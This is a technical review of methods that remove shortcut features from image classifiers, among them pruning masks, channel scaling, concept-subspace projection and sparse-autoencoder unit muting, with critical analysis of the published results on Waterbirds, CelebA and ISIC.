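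These statements concern upper bounds, and the test bound is loose. It never falls below 2e⁻², or about 0.27, even for a classifier that ignores the shortcuts and makes no errors. It also doesn't contain π_i, so it can't show that removing shortcut weights improves test accuracy. The argument is better at explaining why an ordinary mask has trouble than why a repaired one should work.

The experiments are consistent with the first half of the argument. One test used handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in all but 0.5% of training cases. The original network scored 62.4% on a balanced test set, and a mask trained with the ordinary loss scored 61.0%.

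### Errors as counterexamples

Park and colleagues' own method, debiased contrastive weight pruning (DCWP), needs class labels but no group labels. It looks for counterexamples among the network's errors:

1. Train a second network with the loss (1 − c^q) / q, where c is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each image's influence on the weights by c^q. With q = 0.7, an image with c = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence and one with c = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the network learns the easy images and neglects the exceptions.
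2. Treat the training images that this network misclassifies as counterexamples.
3. Train a mask over the main network, showing the counterexamples more often than the other images. A contrastive loss, which rewards similar activations for chosen pairs, also pulls counterexamples towards other images of their class.
4. Fine-tune the remaining weights with the same losses.

Park and colleagues report these accuracies for data sets in which 0.5% of the training images break the shortcut:

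| Data set | Original network | Mask with ordinary loss | DCWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.4% | 61.0% | 93.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 22.0% | 23.9% | 35.9% |
| Biased FFHQ (portraits) | 52.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The portrait figures cover only test images that break the shortcut, while the other two rows use balanced test sets. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.0% to 79.3%. The same retraining without pruning reached 67.9%, so pruning accounts for about 11 points of the 32-point gain.

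The method depends on finding real exceptions to the spurious correlation. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% exceptions, 86% of the images the second network flagged were real exceptions, and DCWP reached 41.6% accuracy. With a simpler detector, a network whose training stopped early, 20% of the flagged images were real exceptions, and accuracy fell to 36.2%.

On ISIC, the errors can't include the missing group, malignant lesions with a patch. When Le and colleagues ran DCWP on a ResNet50, worst-group accuracy rose only from 34.4% to 45.1% on ISIC and fell from 74.9% to 66.4% on Waterbirds. Their networks also classified about 99% of the training images correctly, so the researchers had to use earlier checkpoints to collect enough errors.

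### Clusters as counterexamples

Le and colleagues' method, PruSC (for "Pruning Spurious Correlations"), looks for counterexamples in the network's activations instead. Images that share a shortcut tend to have similar activations, so they may form a cluster even if nobody has named what they share. The procedure is:

1. Record the activations that enter the final layer for every training image, and sort them into eight clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest cluster centre. The clustering ignores the labels and covers all classes together.
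2. Assign a cluster to a class if at least 90% of its images have that label. Treat any other images in it as exceptions, such as a waterbird on land that lies among landbirds.
3. Build a set with equal numbers of images per class. Take all the exceptions first, then draw the rest in equal numbers from the class's own clusters and from mixed ones. This set is typically about a tenth the size of the training data.
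4. Train the mask on this set, adding a contrastive loss to the classification error and the penalty on the scores.
5. Remove about half the weights and fine-tune the rest on the same set for a few epochs, without the contrastive loss.

For each chosen image (the anchor), the positives are images of the same class from other clusters. The negatives are images from the anchor's own cluster, whatever their class. If z is the anchor's list of activations, the contrastive loss is

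ℓ = − Σ_i log [ exp(z·z_i⁺/τ) / (Σ_p exp(z·z_p⁺/τ) + Σ_n exp(z·z_n⁻/τ)) ]

where z⁺ and z⁻ belong to positives and negatives. Suppose there is one of each, τ is 1, and the anchor's similarity is 0.2 to the positive and 0.9 to the negative. The loss is 1.10. If the two similarities were swapped, it would be 0.40. The mask can therefore lower the loss by deleting weights that make images in one cluster alike.

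This creates pressure, absent in error-based methods, for the mask to delete patch weights on ISIC even though one group is missing. In a ResNet18 trained on ISIC, benign lesions with patches lie apart from those without. If the clustering separates the two sets, the loss pulls them together, and the patch is the most consistent difference between them.

The loss does not distinguish shortcut clusters from other clusters. If ducks and gulls formed separate clusters, it would also suppress the features that separate them. That may do little harm when the label is only "waterbird", but it could do significant harm if the same features help to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

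For CelebA, Le and colleagues have only weak evidence that clusters follow the shortcut (gender) more closely than the label (hair colour). With eight clusters, an average of 97.3% of the images in a cluster shared its most common gender, and 97.0% shared its most common hair colour. But by their counts, 96.4% of the training images show either a blond woman or a man without blond hair, so clusters that sorted images perfectly by hair colour alone would also reach about 96.4% for gender. The two-dimensional plots are better evidence, because they show people with beards and young people in separate regions within one hair colour.

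### What pruning adds on CelebA

PruSC changes the training set as well as the network, so its gain could come from either. Le and colleagues separated the parts in a ResNet18:

| Procedure | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 50.2% | 89.4% |
| No pruning, fine-tune the last layer on the selected set | 79.5% | 83.8% |
| No pruning, fine-tune all layers on the selected set | 78.9% | 87.9% |
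| Prune with the ordinary loss, then fine-tune | 41.8% | 91.5% |
| Prune with the contrastive loss, no fine-tuning | 43.7% | 89.6% |
| Prune with the contrastive loss, then fine-tune (PruSC) | 89.6% | 90.1% |

Fine-tuning on the selected images accounts for about 29 of the 39 points that PruSC gains on the worst group. Pruning adds the other 10, close to the 11 points in Park and colleagues' experiment. Without fine-tuning, Le and colleagues' pruned network scored below the original, which weakens their claim that the trained network already contains a subnetwork that uses only core features. The pruned structure may be a better starting point for fine-tuning without being robust itself.

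Worst-group accuracy after ordinary pruning was 41.8%, which is 8 points below the original, though Le and colleagues describe it as unchanged. It is also 37 points below the result of fine-tuning all layers without pruning. Ordinary pruning may have deleted weights that the later fine-tuning needed to recover the core feature.

The best share of weights to remove was about 40% to 50%. Up to 70%, average accuracy hardly changed while worst-group accuracy varied much more, and beyond that both collapsed. An engineer without group labels would see only average accuracy, which is too flat to reveal the best share. Using about 50% everywhere avoids the choice, but the support for that share comes from a data set with group labels.

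Because the loss isn't specific to one shortcut, a single mask can weaken several. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 91.0% on blond men and from 42.3% to 92.1% on blond people with beards, though the test set has only 64 blond people with beards. But when Le and colleagues grouped the test images by hair colour and age, they found that the mask had lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.2% to 82.0%. Accuracy fell most for older people without blond hair, perhaps because grey hair is easy to confuse with blond.

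### The falling s-score on ISIC

PruSC raised the ResNet50's worst-group accuracy on ISIC from 34.4% to 75.1%, while average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. In Le and colleagues' later study, PruSC reached 73% on a ResNet18 and cut the average s-score from 0.40 to 0.18. They report that the mask removed 48% of the whole network and 65% of the last layer's weights.

A network repaired by deep feature reweighting was nearly as accurate as the pruned one, but its average s-score was almost unchanged. The pruned network's lower score suggests that its remaining units respond less to the patch, so its accuracy depends less on large patch signals cancelling out. An unusual patch could disrupt that cancellation.

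However, the average can fall for at least three reasons. The mask may have disconnected units that focused on the patch, changed what the remaining units respond to, or silenced some of the remaining units. Silenced units are a problem for the measurement because a unit with an empty heatmap scores 0, and deleting half of a network's weights could produce many such units. Scoring the same units before and after pruning, and counting the empty heatmaps, would separate these explanations. The margin test with inserted patches would show whether reliance on the patch also fell.

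### Masks trained with one group left out

Le and colleagues also used masks to find out where the ResNet18 stores information about a group. They froze the network, left one group out of the training images, trained a mask on the rest and pruned the network to 80% of its weights. They then tested it on all four groups. The accuracies in their bar chart, in per cent, are:

| Group left out | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
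|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 92 | 99 | 57 | 37 |
| Benign, no patch | 18 | 99 | 87 | 62 |
| Benign, patch | 93 | 93 | 49 | 45 |

The paper's text and chart give different accuracies for the last row. The text gives 99% for both benign groups and about 49% for both malignant groups. In both versions, leaving out the images with patches nearly equalises accuracy with and without a patch. The 20-point gap for malignant lesions shrinks to 4 points in the chart and to about zero in the text.

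The reason may be that, without those images, no training picture contains a patch, so a filter that responds only to patches always outputs zero. The penalty on the scores can then remove its weights without increasing the training loss, much as relevance-based pruning would. The engineer still has to know which images have patches to leave them out.

Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch also falls, from 57% to 49%. Le and colleagues conclude that the removed weights carried information about both patches and malignancy, as the weights of mixed filters would. Class balance probably doesn't explain the fall, because leaving out 5,526 benign images raises the malignant share of the training set from 12% to 20%, which should make the network call more lesions malignant. But pruning may reduce accuracy somewhat whichever weights it removes. A mask trained on all three groups and pruned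 to the same ratio would show how much of the 8-point drop comes from pruning alone.

The row for benign lesions without a patch shows why a repair shouldn't be judged by one group. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rises from 37% to 62%, but the network now labels 82% of benign lesions without a patch as malignant and only 1% of benign lesions with a patch, so it depends on the patch more than before.

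### Scaling channels instead of deleting weights

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, leave the network's filters untouched and scale the final channels, which makes their method a form of soft pruning. Each channel gets two learned numbers, w and b, and its value x becomes

t(x) = w(x − b) + b

With w = 1 the channel stays as it was, and with w = 0 it always outputs b and carries no information.

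To choose these numbers, Li and colleagues compute the average activations of each class and count an image as a minority image if its activations are closer to another class's average than to its own. For each class, they average the activations of the minority and majority images separately and take the midpoint between the two averages as a target. Training adjusts w and b to move the activations of all images in the class as close to that target as possible.

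Suppose a background channel outputs 2 for birds on water and −2 for birds on land, so most waterbirds get 2 and most landbirds get −2. The target for each class is the midpoint of these two outputs, which is 0, so the best setting is w = 0 and b = 0. A channel for the type of bird outputs 1 for every waterbird and −1 for every landbird. Its targets are 1 and −1, so the best w is 1.

The method works only if the shortcut is strong. In Li and colleagues' model, the core feature has size 1 and the shortcut has size B and agrees with the label with probability ρ. The minority images can be separated if

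(2ρ − 1)² B⁴ > 1

At ρ = 0.95, B must exceed about 1.05. If the shortcut is weaker, the minority images are closest to their own class average, so the method finds no minority to average and skips the class. The shortcut may still do harm by determining the prediction for images whose core feature is faint.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.1% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 84.3% on CelebA and from 31.2% to 70.2% on CheXpert. Average accuracy on CheXpert fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. Li and colleagues learn the scaling from validation images, so part of the Waterbirds gain may again come from the balanced backgrounds in those images. They also retrain the last layer on equal numbers of majority and minority images. On Waterbirds, that step alone reached 86.9%, scaling with ordinary retraining reached 87.9%, and the two together reached 91.4%.

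Li and colleagues tested the scaling numbers by discarding the channels with the lowest w. Both worst-group and average accuracy stayed higher than when they discarded the same share of channels at random. Le and colleagues did not run this random control when they removed high-scoring units. The result still doesn't show that the discarded channels carried the shortcut, because in Li and colleagues' model the best w for a channel of pure noise is also 0, and discarding noise should do less harm than discarding random channels. Inserting or swapping backgrounds and measuring how each low-w channel responds would show whether it carries the shortcut or only noise.

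Their heatmaps raise a similar doubt. On Waterbirds the focus moved from the background to the bird, as it should, but on CelebA it moved from the hair to the face, which is strange for a network that has to recognise hair colour.

### Pruning for size alone

Engineers usually prune networks to save memory and time, not to remove shortcuts, and they often do it by deleting the weights closest to zero. This could weaken a shortcut by accident, but there is also reason to expect it to strengthen one. Blond men make up 1.5% of the CelebA training set that Le and colleagues used, so weights that help only with these images do little to lower the average error.

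Their result for ordinary pruning fits this expectation. Worst-group accuracy fell from 50.2% to 41.8% while average accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.5%. But this is a single result from a learned mask, and Park and colleagues' ordinary mask had little effect either way. Hooker and colleagues found earlier that compressed networks may forget certain examples, which would also put small groups at risk.

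*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) examines how pruning affects explanations. The researchers trained a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes, deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained again, repeating these steps to remove more weights. Accuracy was 84.2% before pruning, 85.6% with 30% of the weights removed and 84.0% with 70% removed.

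The explanations changed much more than the accuracy. Suwal and colleagues extracted the visual concepts that mattered most for the class "parachute". With 10% to 20% of the weights removed, the concepts still showed canopies and stripes. From 30%, water and unrelated textures also appeared, and the network seemed to rely more on the background. At 70%, most concepts were mixed or irrelevant. The researchers judged this by eye for only one class, and the data set has no group labels to confirm it. One heatmap method also became more faithful at 50% to 70%, meaning that removing the pixels it marked as important hurt accuracy more. A sharper or more faithful heatmap therefore doesn't guarantee that the network still relies on core features.

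Robustness and sparsity can nevertheless increase together. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, the size of the steps taken in training. Larger steps produced networks that relied less on shortcuts and kept more of their accuracy after losing whole filters. Barsbey and colleagues attribute an important part of the effect to confident errors on images where the shortcut fails.

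In these experiments, training makes the network both robust and easy to prune, and pruning only measures the second. Someone who compared finished networks might wrongly credit pruning for the greater robustness of the easily pruned ones. Le and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing pruned and unpruned versions of the same trained network. Suwal and colleagues' network is a third case, because they retrain it in each round from its starting weights on the same data, so it can relearn any shortcut those data contain.

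### Dropping parts of the image in CLIP

Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, prune the input and leave every weight in place. They used a transformer version of CLIP that cuts each image into 256 squares, and dropped half the squares to save computation. The table gives the average relative change in worst-group accuracy over eight data sets:

| How the method chooses squares | Change in worst-group accuracy |
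|---|---|
| Attention at a middle layer (FastV) | +2.3% |
| Redundancy between squares (FiCoCo) | +2.3% |
| Attention, then merging similar squares (PACT) | −7.1% |
| Blacking out the background first (MARS) | −31.6% |
| Match with a text description of the class | −36.7% |

Keeping the squares that best match a text such as "a photo of a bird" works poorly, partly because the background can match the text better than the bird does. Zawish and Davy suggest that CLIP learned this from captions, since many different-looking birds appear against the same kind of background.

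Blacking out the background had opposite effects on different datasets, which the average doesn't show. It raised worst-group accuracy by 82.5% on UrbanCars and 25.6% on Waterbirds, where the shortcut is in the background, but lowered it by 70.0% on ImageNet-9. Even where it helped, it didn't repair the network, which would rely on the background again if given the whole image.

Zawish and Davy propose a test to predict which result will occur. The test is to compare how well the background and the object match the text, and to black out the background if it matches better. The prediction was right for seven of the eight data sets (p = 0.035). Excluding one data set on which worst-group accuracy was zero both before and after, it was right for six of seven (p = 0.063).

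The way the researchers locate the object undermines this result. Where they expected a background shortcut, they treated the part of the image that matched the text least as the object. For data sets such as CelebA, where the shortcut is part of the face, they reversed the rule. Choosing the rule this way nearly fixes the answer in advance, so the test may mostly reflect what they already believed about each data set. An engineer who doesn't know where the shortcut is wouldn't know which rule to apply.

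## Removing a direction when filters carry both signals

Deleting a filter removes everything it carries. That works if the shortcut and the core feature occupy separate filters, but many filters in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is that a network has to represent more features than it has units, so features share units. Each feature then corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an engineer can remove that direction while keeping all the units.

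### Two mixed filters

Consider a bird classifier whose last layer receives only two channels. Let c be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let s be 1 for a water background and −1 for land. Relative to their average outputs, filter 1 produces c + s and filter 2 produces c − s:

| Image | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Both filters after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2 | 0 | 1 |
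| Waterbird on land | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Landbird on land | −2 | 0 | −1 |

If an engineer deletes filter 2, filter 1 outputs 0 for both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so no last layer can separate these two groups. Deleting filter 1 instead causes the same problem for waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

The difference between the filters is 2s, which depends only on the background. To remove it, the engineer takes the direction v = (1, −1)/√2 and replaces each image's activations a with

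a − (v · a) v

This operation is a projection. Here it sets both filters to their average, c, which keeps the bird signal and removes the background signal.

A last layer with equal weights on the two filters would also cancel the background, and deep feature reweighting (DFR) can find such weights. But the background would still be in the activations, and anyone who later refitted the last layer on skewed data could bring the shortcut back. The projection removes the background from the activations, so no last layer can use it. The projection doesn't make the network smaller, but the engineer can merge it into the next layer's weights to avoid slowing the network down.

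### How correlation tilts the direction

In a real network, the engineer has to estimate v from images. A simple estimate is the average activation on water backgrounds minus the average on land backgrounds. Suppose that the two kinds of bird are equally common and 95% of each stand on the matching background. Then s averages 1 on water and −1 on land, while c averages 0.9 on water and −0.9 on land. The estimated direction therefore contains 0.9 parts bird for every part background, which puts it 42 degrees away from the true one.

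Projecting out this tilted direction leaves only the combination perpendicular to it, c − 0.9s:

| Image | Remaining signal |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.9 |
| Landbird on water | −1.9 |
| Landbird on land | −0.1 |

The background still affects the output, but with the opposite sign. A little noise would now cause errors on the common groups, and the rare groups would be easy to classify.

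Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) report in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* that existing methods for removing a concept tend to remove part of the core feature too. On Waterbirds, three of these methods produced classifiers that did much worse on common groups, such as landbirds on land, than on rare ones.

One of the three, iterative null-space projection (INLP), fits a linear classifier that predicts the shortcut, projects out the classifier's weights, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the shortcut. This stopping rule is harmful when the core and shortcut features are correlated, because the type of bird still predicts the background after INLP has removed the background information, so the next round removes information about the bird. Holstege and colleagues show that INLP removes both features from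 artificial data with 20 numbers per example, where the core and shortcut features have a correlation of 0.8.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from predicting the shortcut. For the same artificial data, its formula replaces the core feature with

core − 0.8 × shortcut

This combination is uncorrelated with the shortcut in the training data, but correlated with it in data where the two features are independent. This would explain why Holstege and colleagues could still recover information about the shortcut after applying LEACE when they tested on such data.

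### Estimating both directions together

Holstege and colleagues' own method, joint subspace estimation (JSE), looks for the core and shortcut directions at the same time:

1. Fit two logistic regressions to the activations, one for the shortcut and one for the label, while keeping their weight vectors perpendicular.
2. If the label's direction passes two tests, project it out and repeat step 1. Continue until no label direction passes. The current shortcut direction is then perpendicular to every label direction found.
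3. If the shortcut direction passes the same tests, add it to the list of shortcut directions, project the whole list out of the original activations and start again. Stop when no new shortcut direction passes.

A direction passes if it predicts its own concept more accurately than always guessing the most common value, and more accurately than it predicts the other concept. INLP applies only the first test. The second would have stopped INLP from removing the bird, because a direction that mostly encodes the bird predicts the label better than it predicts the background.

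JSE needs to know, for every image, the label and whether the shortcut is present. Holstege and colleagues applied it to the last-layer activations of a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA. It gave better worst-group accuracy than the other removal methods, especially when the correlation was strong, but its accuracy still fell as the correlation rose. They suspect sampling noise, which is plausible because only images from the rare groups can be used to separate the bird's signal from the shortcut's. The next section covers soft pruning along principal components, which is meant for shortcuts that the available data don't contain.

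The JSE experiments also included a control on BERT, a language model. The task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. BERT was trained only on examples without the exclamation marks, so it had no reason to rely on them, and removing the shortcut should have changed nothing. JSE did not reduce accuracy, but the other methods did, and their losses grew with the correlation between the shortcut and the label in the data used to estimate the direction. An engineer could run the same check on an image classifier by training it on pictures without the shortcut and then applying the planned removal.

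JSE assumes that the core and shortcut directions are perpendicular. Suppose instead that filter 1 outputs c + s and filter 2 outputs c. Subtracting filter 2 from filter 1 still isolates the background, so a background classifier would have weights along (1, −1). Projecting out that direction again sets both filters to their average, which is now c + s/2, so half of the shortcut remains. This happens because the weights that read a feature out of a layer can differ from the direction along which the feature changes the activations. Deleting filter 1 would work better here because the background affects only that filter.

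Holstege and colleagues argue that real layers have enough dimensions for perpendicular directions to capture much of each concept. They don't test this assumption directly, and JSE's good results on Waterbirds and CelebA support it only indirectly.

### Using a subspace to choose filters

A projection corrects the activations but leaves every filter in place. *Concept-Aware Pruning via Disentangled Subspaces for Robust Convolutional Networks* (Danek and Ramaswamy, 2026) describes a three-stage method that uses a projection to decide which filters to delete.

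In the first stage, they divide a layer's activations into subspaces. They use a late-middle layer of VGG16 with 512 channels and learn four subspaces of 128 dimensions each from 500 images of one class. The learning procedure comes from *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. It looks for perpendicular subspaces that each contribute strongly to the class score on a different set of typical images. If the columns of U_k span subspace k, then

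a = U₁U₁ᵀa + U₂U₂ᵀa + U₃U₃ᵀa + U₄U₄ᵀa

so splitting the activations and adding the parts back together leaves the network's output unchanged.

In the second stage, someone identifies the subspace that carries the shortcut and sets its matrix to zero, which removes that term from the sum. Danek and Ramaswamy choose the subspace by looking at heatmaps and, where images have watermark labels, by checking how well the relevance in each subspace predicts the watermark. The heatmap method needs no shortcut labels, but it has the limits described earlier for people who don't know what to expect.

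The third stage prunes filters with the relevance criterion of Yeom and colleagues. Relevance can no longer flow through the deleted subspace, so a filter that mainly responded to the watermark receives little relevance and becomes a candidate for removal. This solves a problem with relevance pruning, which normally keeps shortcut filters because the network relies on them. Danek and Ramaswamy remove 5% of the filters at a time, up to 80%, and fine-tune the network for two epochs after each step.

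The researchers bypass the zeroed subspace during fine-tuning and remove the added layers at the end, so the final network is robust only if pruning has removed the right filters. This is a weakness when filters carry both signals. Suppose 3 units of a filter's relevance come from the watermark and 1 from the box. Zeroing the watermark subspace lowers the filter's relevance from 4 to 1, which may still be enough for it to survive pruning. Once the added layers are removed, the filter again responds fully to the watermark. Keeping the projection permanently would avoid this.

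As a demonstration, Danek and Ramaswamy removed the subspace for the ball from a network that recognises basketball scenes. The pruned network's heatmaps then showed less relevance on the ball and more on faces, jerseys and court markings. The method can therefore reduce reliance on a chosen concept, but the engineer doesn't control which features the network relies on instead, and here they included the court, which is background.

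### Cartons and crates

Danek and Ramaswamy tested the method on two pairs of ImageNet classes in which one class often carries watermarks. They used average precision to measure how well a subspace isolates the watermark. They ranked the images by relevance in the subspace, calculated at each watermarked image the share of images ranked so far that were watermarked, and averaged these shares. For example, if there are only two watermarked images and they rank first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A random ranking has an average precision of about the overall share of watermarked images.

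In the first pair, the network had to distinguish cartons from dugongs (large sea mammals). Danek and Ramaswamy report an average precision of 0.97 for the watermark subspace. The worst group was watermarked dugongs, which a network relying on watermarks would mistake for cartons. Accuracy on this group was up to 60 percentage points higher than with ordinary relevance pruning, with no loss of accuracy on a test set balanced across the four groups.

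The 60-point gain is the largest reported, so it doesn't describe every level of pruning. It is also a difference between two pruned networks. Ordinary relevance pruning may have made the network more dependent on watermarks, in which case part of the gain comes from avoiding that added dependence. Comparing against the unpruned network with its watermark subspace zeroed would show what deleting filters adds.

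The second pair, crates and packets, look much more alike. The average precision was only about 0.72, and the unpruned network correctly classified only about 60% of watermarked packets. Concept-aware pruning did slightly better than ordinary pruning, but the network still relied heavily on the watermark.

*Concept-Aware Pruning for Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a Princeton thesis on the method, also applies it to fairness and reports better accuracy for under-represented groups than ordinary pruning. Fairness may be a harder case than watermarks because, as Danek and Ramaswamy point out, features in the same part of the picture, such as blond hair and light skin, are difficult to put into separate subspaces.

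### Re-encoding during fine-tuning

Danek and Ramaswamy suggest that the network for crates and packets may have re-encoded the watermark during fine-tuning, in subspaces that they hadn't removed. Re-encoding is more likely when the task is hard, because the network then has few other features that reduce its error. They exempted the layer with the subspaces from pruning, but the earlier layers that feed it can still change. Recomputing the subspaces after every round of fine-tuning would address this, but it took too much computation for their experiments. They couldn't skip fine-tuning either, since accuracy collapsed without it.

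Another explanation, suggested by the low average precision, is that the subspace may never have captured much of the watermark signal. Zeroing it would then leave the rest of the signal in place, with no need for the signal to move to other directions. Testing the network after zeroing the subspace but before fine-tuning would distinguish the two explanations. If the network still mistakes watermarked packets for crates, the subspace missed the signal. If the errors stop but return after fine-tuning, the network has relearned the shortcut.

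The network can also relearn the watermark in its original subspace, because the researchers turn off the zeroing during fine-tuning and the surviving filters can strengthen the signal there. They fine-tuned on 650 images from each class. If watermarks were still more common on crates in these images, relying on them would still have reduced the error. An engineer could keep the subspace at zero throughout fine-tuning, so that the watermark can't pass through its original direction, and use data where the watermark doesn't predict the label, so that relearning it in another direction wouldn't reduce the error.

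### Muting units of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, which has a larger set of mostly inactive units, is another way to separate mixed signals. In the bird example, it might learn separate units for waterbirds, landbirds, water and land, even though both filters mix bird and background.

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) use these units to remove a shortcut without changing the classifier:

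1. Train the autoencoder on the activations x that enter the last layer. Its loss is the squared difference between x and the reconstruction, plus 0.7 times the sum of the units' absolute activations. The second term makes most units inactive.
2. Tag a small set of images for the presence of the shortcut, and compute the correlation between each unit's activation and the tag.
3. Set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero.
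4. Decode the remaining units into ordinary activations and pass these to the original last layer.

Selecting units by their correlation with the shortcut can also pick out core units when the images are skewed. Ahsan and colleagues avoid this by tagging equal numbers of images from all four groups. In a second version, they use only two groups from the same class, such as benign lesions with and without patches, so a difference in diagnosis can't produce the correlation.

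They compare the method with DFR and with retraining on equal-sized samples from each group. With 25 labelled images per group, worst-group accuracy in per cent was:

| Network and data set | Original | DFR | Equal group samples | Muting, all groups | Muting, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ISIC | 33.5 | 20.6 | 27.7 | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
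| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 78.4 | 59.0 | 83.3 | 81.8 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 58.4 | 53.1 | 41.2 | 45.6 |

For ResNet50 on ISIC, accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch more than doubled, rising by 41 points, and average accuracy rose from 71.6% to 83.0%. Choosing the units from benign images alone worked almost as well, which would be useful where no malignant training image has a patch. The test used only 100 images per group, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 points, but the 41-point gain is far too large to be due to chance.

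DFR made this network worse, probably because 100 images are too few to refit 2,048 weights. With 200 labels per group, DFR reached 73.0%, close to the 74.8% from muting, so muting's main advantage for ResNet50 on ISIC is that it needs fewer labels.

The method doesn't always outperform the alternatives. For AlexNet on Waterbirds, muting doubled worst-group accuracy to 41.2%, but DFR reached 58.4% with the same labels. With 200 labels per group, muting reached 50.3%, DFR 57.0% and equal group samples 72.1%.

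The ranking may be part of the reason. Ahsan and colleagues describe muting the units with the highest correlations, but they don't say that they ignore the sign. If the sign counts and the tag marks water, a unit that responds to land has a negative correlation and ranks last. The network would then keep its evidence for land after losing its evidence for water. A patch has no such opposite, so the problem wouldn't arise on ISIC. Ranking by absolute correlation would fix the problem, although ResNet50's good result on Waterbirds suggests that it isn't always serious.

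### Why muting most units does little harm

Ahsan and colleagues also varied the share of muted units for ResNet50 on Waterbirds. Accuracy rose sharply at first and then stayed level until they had muted more than 70% of the units. They interpret this plateau as a stable separation between shortcut and core features, and conclude that the exact share hardly matters.

The network is unlikely to need 70% of its units to represent a background, so many of the units muted along the plateau must do something else or nothing. The penalty on activations may leave a large share of units permanently inactive, and muting those can't affect the output. The core signal may also be so redundant that the remaining 30% of units carry enough of it. In either case, the plateau would appear even if the ranking identified the shortcut poorly.

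It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from muting. An autoencoder doesn't reproduce its input exactly, and the penalty tends to shrink its output. This could weaken the shortcut or shift the boundary between the classes before anyone mutes a unit. On ISIC, a shift towards "malignant" would raise accuracy on the worst group, and it could raise the average too, because half the test images are malignant.

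The ISIC results for ResNet50 give some reason to suspect that the gain comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction and not from the choice of units. Worst-group accuracy stayed between 74.2% and 74.9% whether Ahsan and colleagues used 25 or 200 labels per group, and whether they tagged two groups or four. They attribute this to units that encode the patch so clearly that any sample of images would be enough to find them. But accuracy would be just as constant if the choice of units made no difference.

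Two controls that Ahsan and colleagues don't report would settle this:

- **Reconstruction only.** Pass the activations through the autoencoder without muting anything. If worst-group accuracy on ISIC stays near 33.5%, muting produced the gain. If it rises to about 75%, the reconstruction did.
- **Random muting.** Mute the same number of randomly chosen units that are active about as often and as strongly as the flagged ones. If this works equally well at 1%, the correlation ranking adds nothing. If accuracy also stays level up to 70%, the plateau reflects inactive or redundant units and says little about the shortcut.

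*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the effect of suppressing single units in an autoencoder trained on an aircraft classifier, after accounting for the reconstruction. Suppressing each of eight selected units everywhere in the image lowered the margin by 0.113 on average, while suppressing random units barely lowered it. The selected units therefore affected the prediction, but each only slightly. Blurring the image regions that these units responded to had a much larger effect, which suggests that the evidence was spread over many units.

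A list of flagged units also applies only to the autoencoder it came from. *SALVE* (2025) reports that ten autoencoders with the same design but different random starts each learned a different set of units, so the engineer has to repeat the ranking whenever the autoencoder is retrained. Ahsan and colleagues repeated their whole procedure, including the autoencoder training, with three random seeds and found little variation in accuracy. Different sets of units can therefore support similarly good repairs.

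### Whether a removed feature can come back

A network may stop responding to a feature even though its activations still carry information about it. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies this in a small artificial network that compresses 16 features into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions along one axis.

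If the cosine of the angle between A's and B's directions is ρ, projecting out B's direction leaves a share 1 − ρ² of A's squared length, or 19% when ρ is 0.9. An oblique projection could preserve A fully, but it would have to amplify some other activations by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 2.3 times at the same cosine. When ρ is 1 or −1, projecting out B removes A entirely, and no linear operation can separate the two features.

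Samanta and colleagues then trained the network to stop indicating B in its output, keeping the hidden layer fixed. Across 100 networks, the AUC for detecting B was 0.505 after this training, close to chance. Restoring only the constant added to B's score before negative scores are set to zero raised the AUC to 0.815. The training had mainly pushed B's scores below zero, but before they were set to zero, inputs with B still tended to score higher than inputs without it.

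The recovery was partial. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. It also required the old value of the constant, so an attack would need an earlier copy of the network. But an engineer who fine-tunes a repaired classifier could change such a constant by accident.

When Samanta and colleagues let the hidden layer change too, restoring the constant no longer helped, and a linear probe could barely detect B. A more flexible probe still reached an AUC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before the training, so B's signal had not been completely deleted. But it was very weak, and adding a little noise reduced the AUC to chance.

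Their most useful finding for pruning is that B weakened because it added error to the reconstruction of the other features. Training only the other 15 outputs shrank B's contribution to the hidden layer from 0.2 to 0.0025. B was independent of the other features, so it couldn't help to reconstruct them. Samanta and colleagues prove a simplified version of this result, but the proof doesn't apply to a correlated feature, which can help to predict the others. This is another reason to fine-tune pruned classifiers on balanced data, where a shortcut mostly interferes with the other features.

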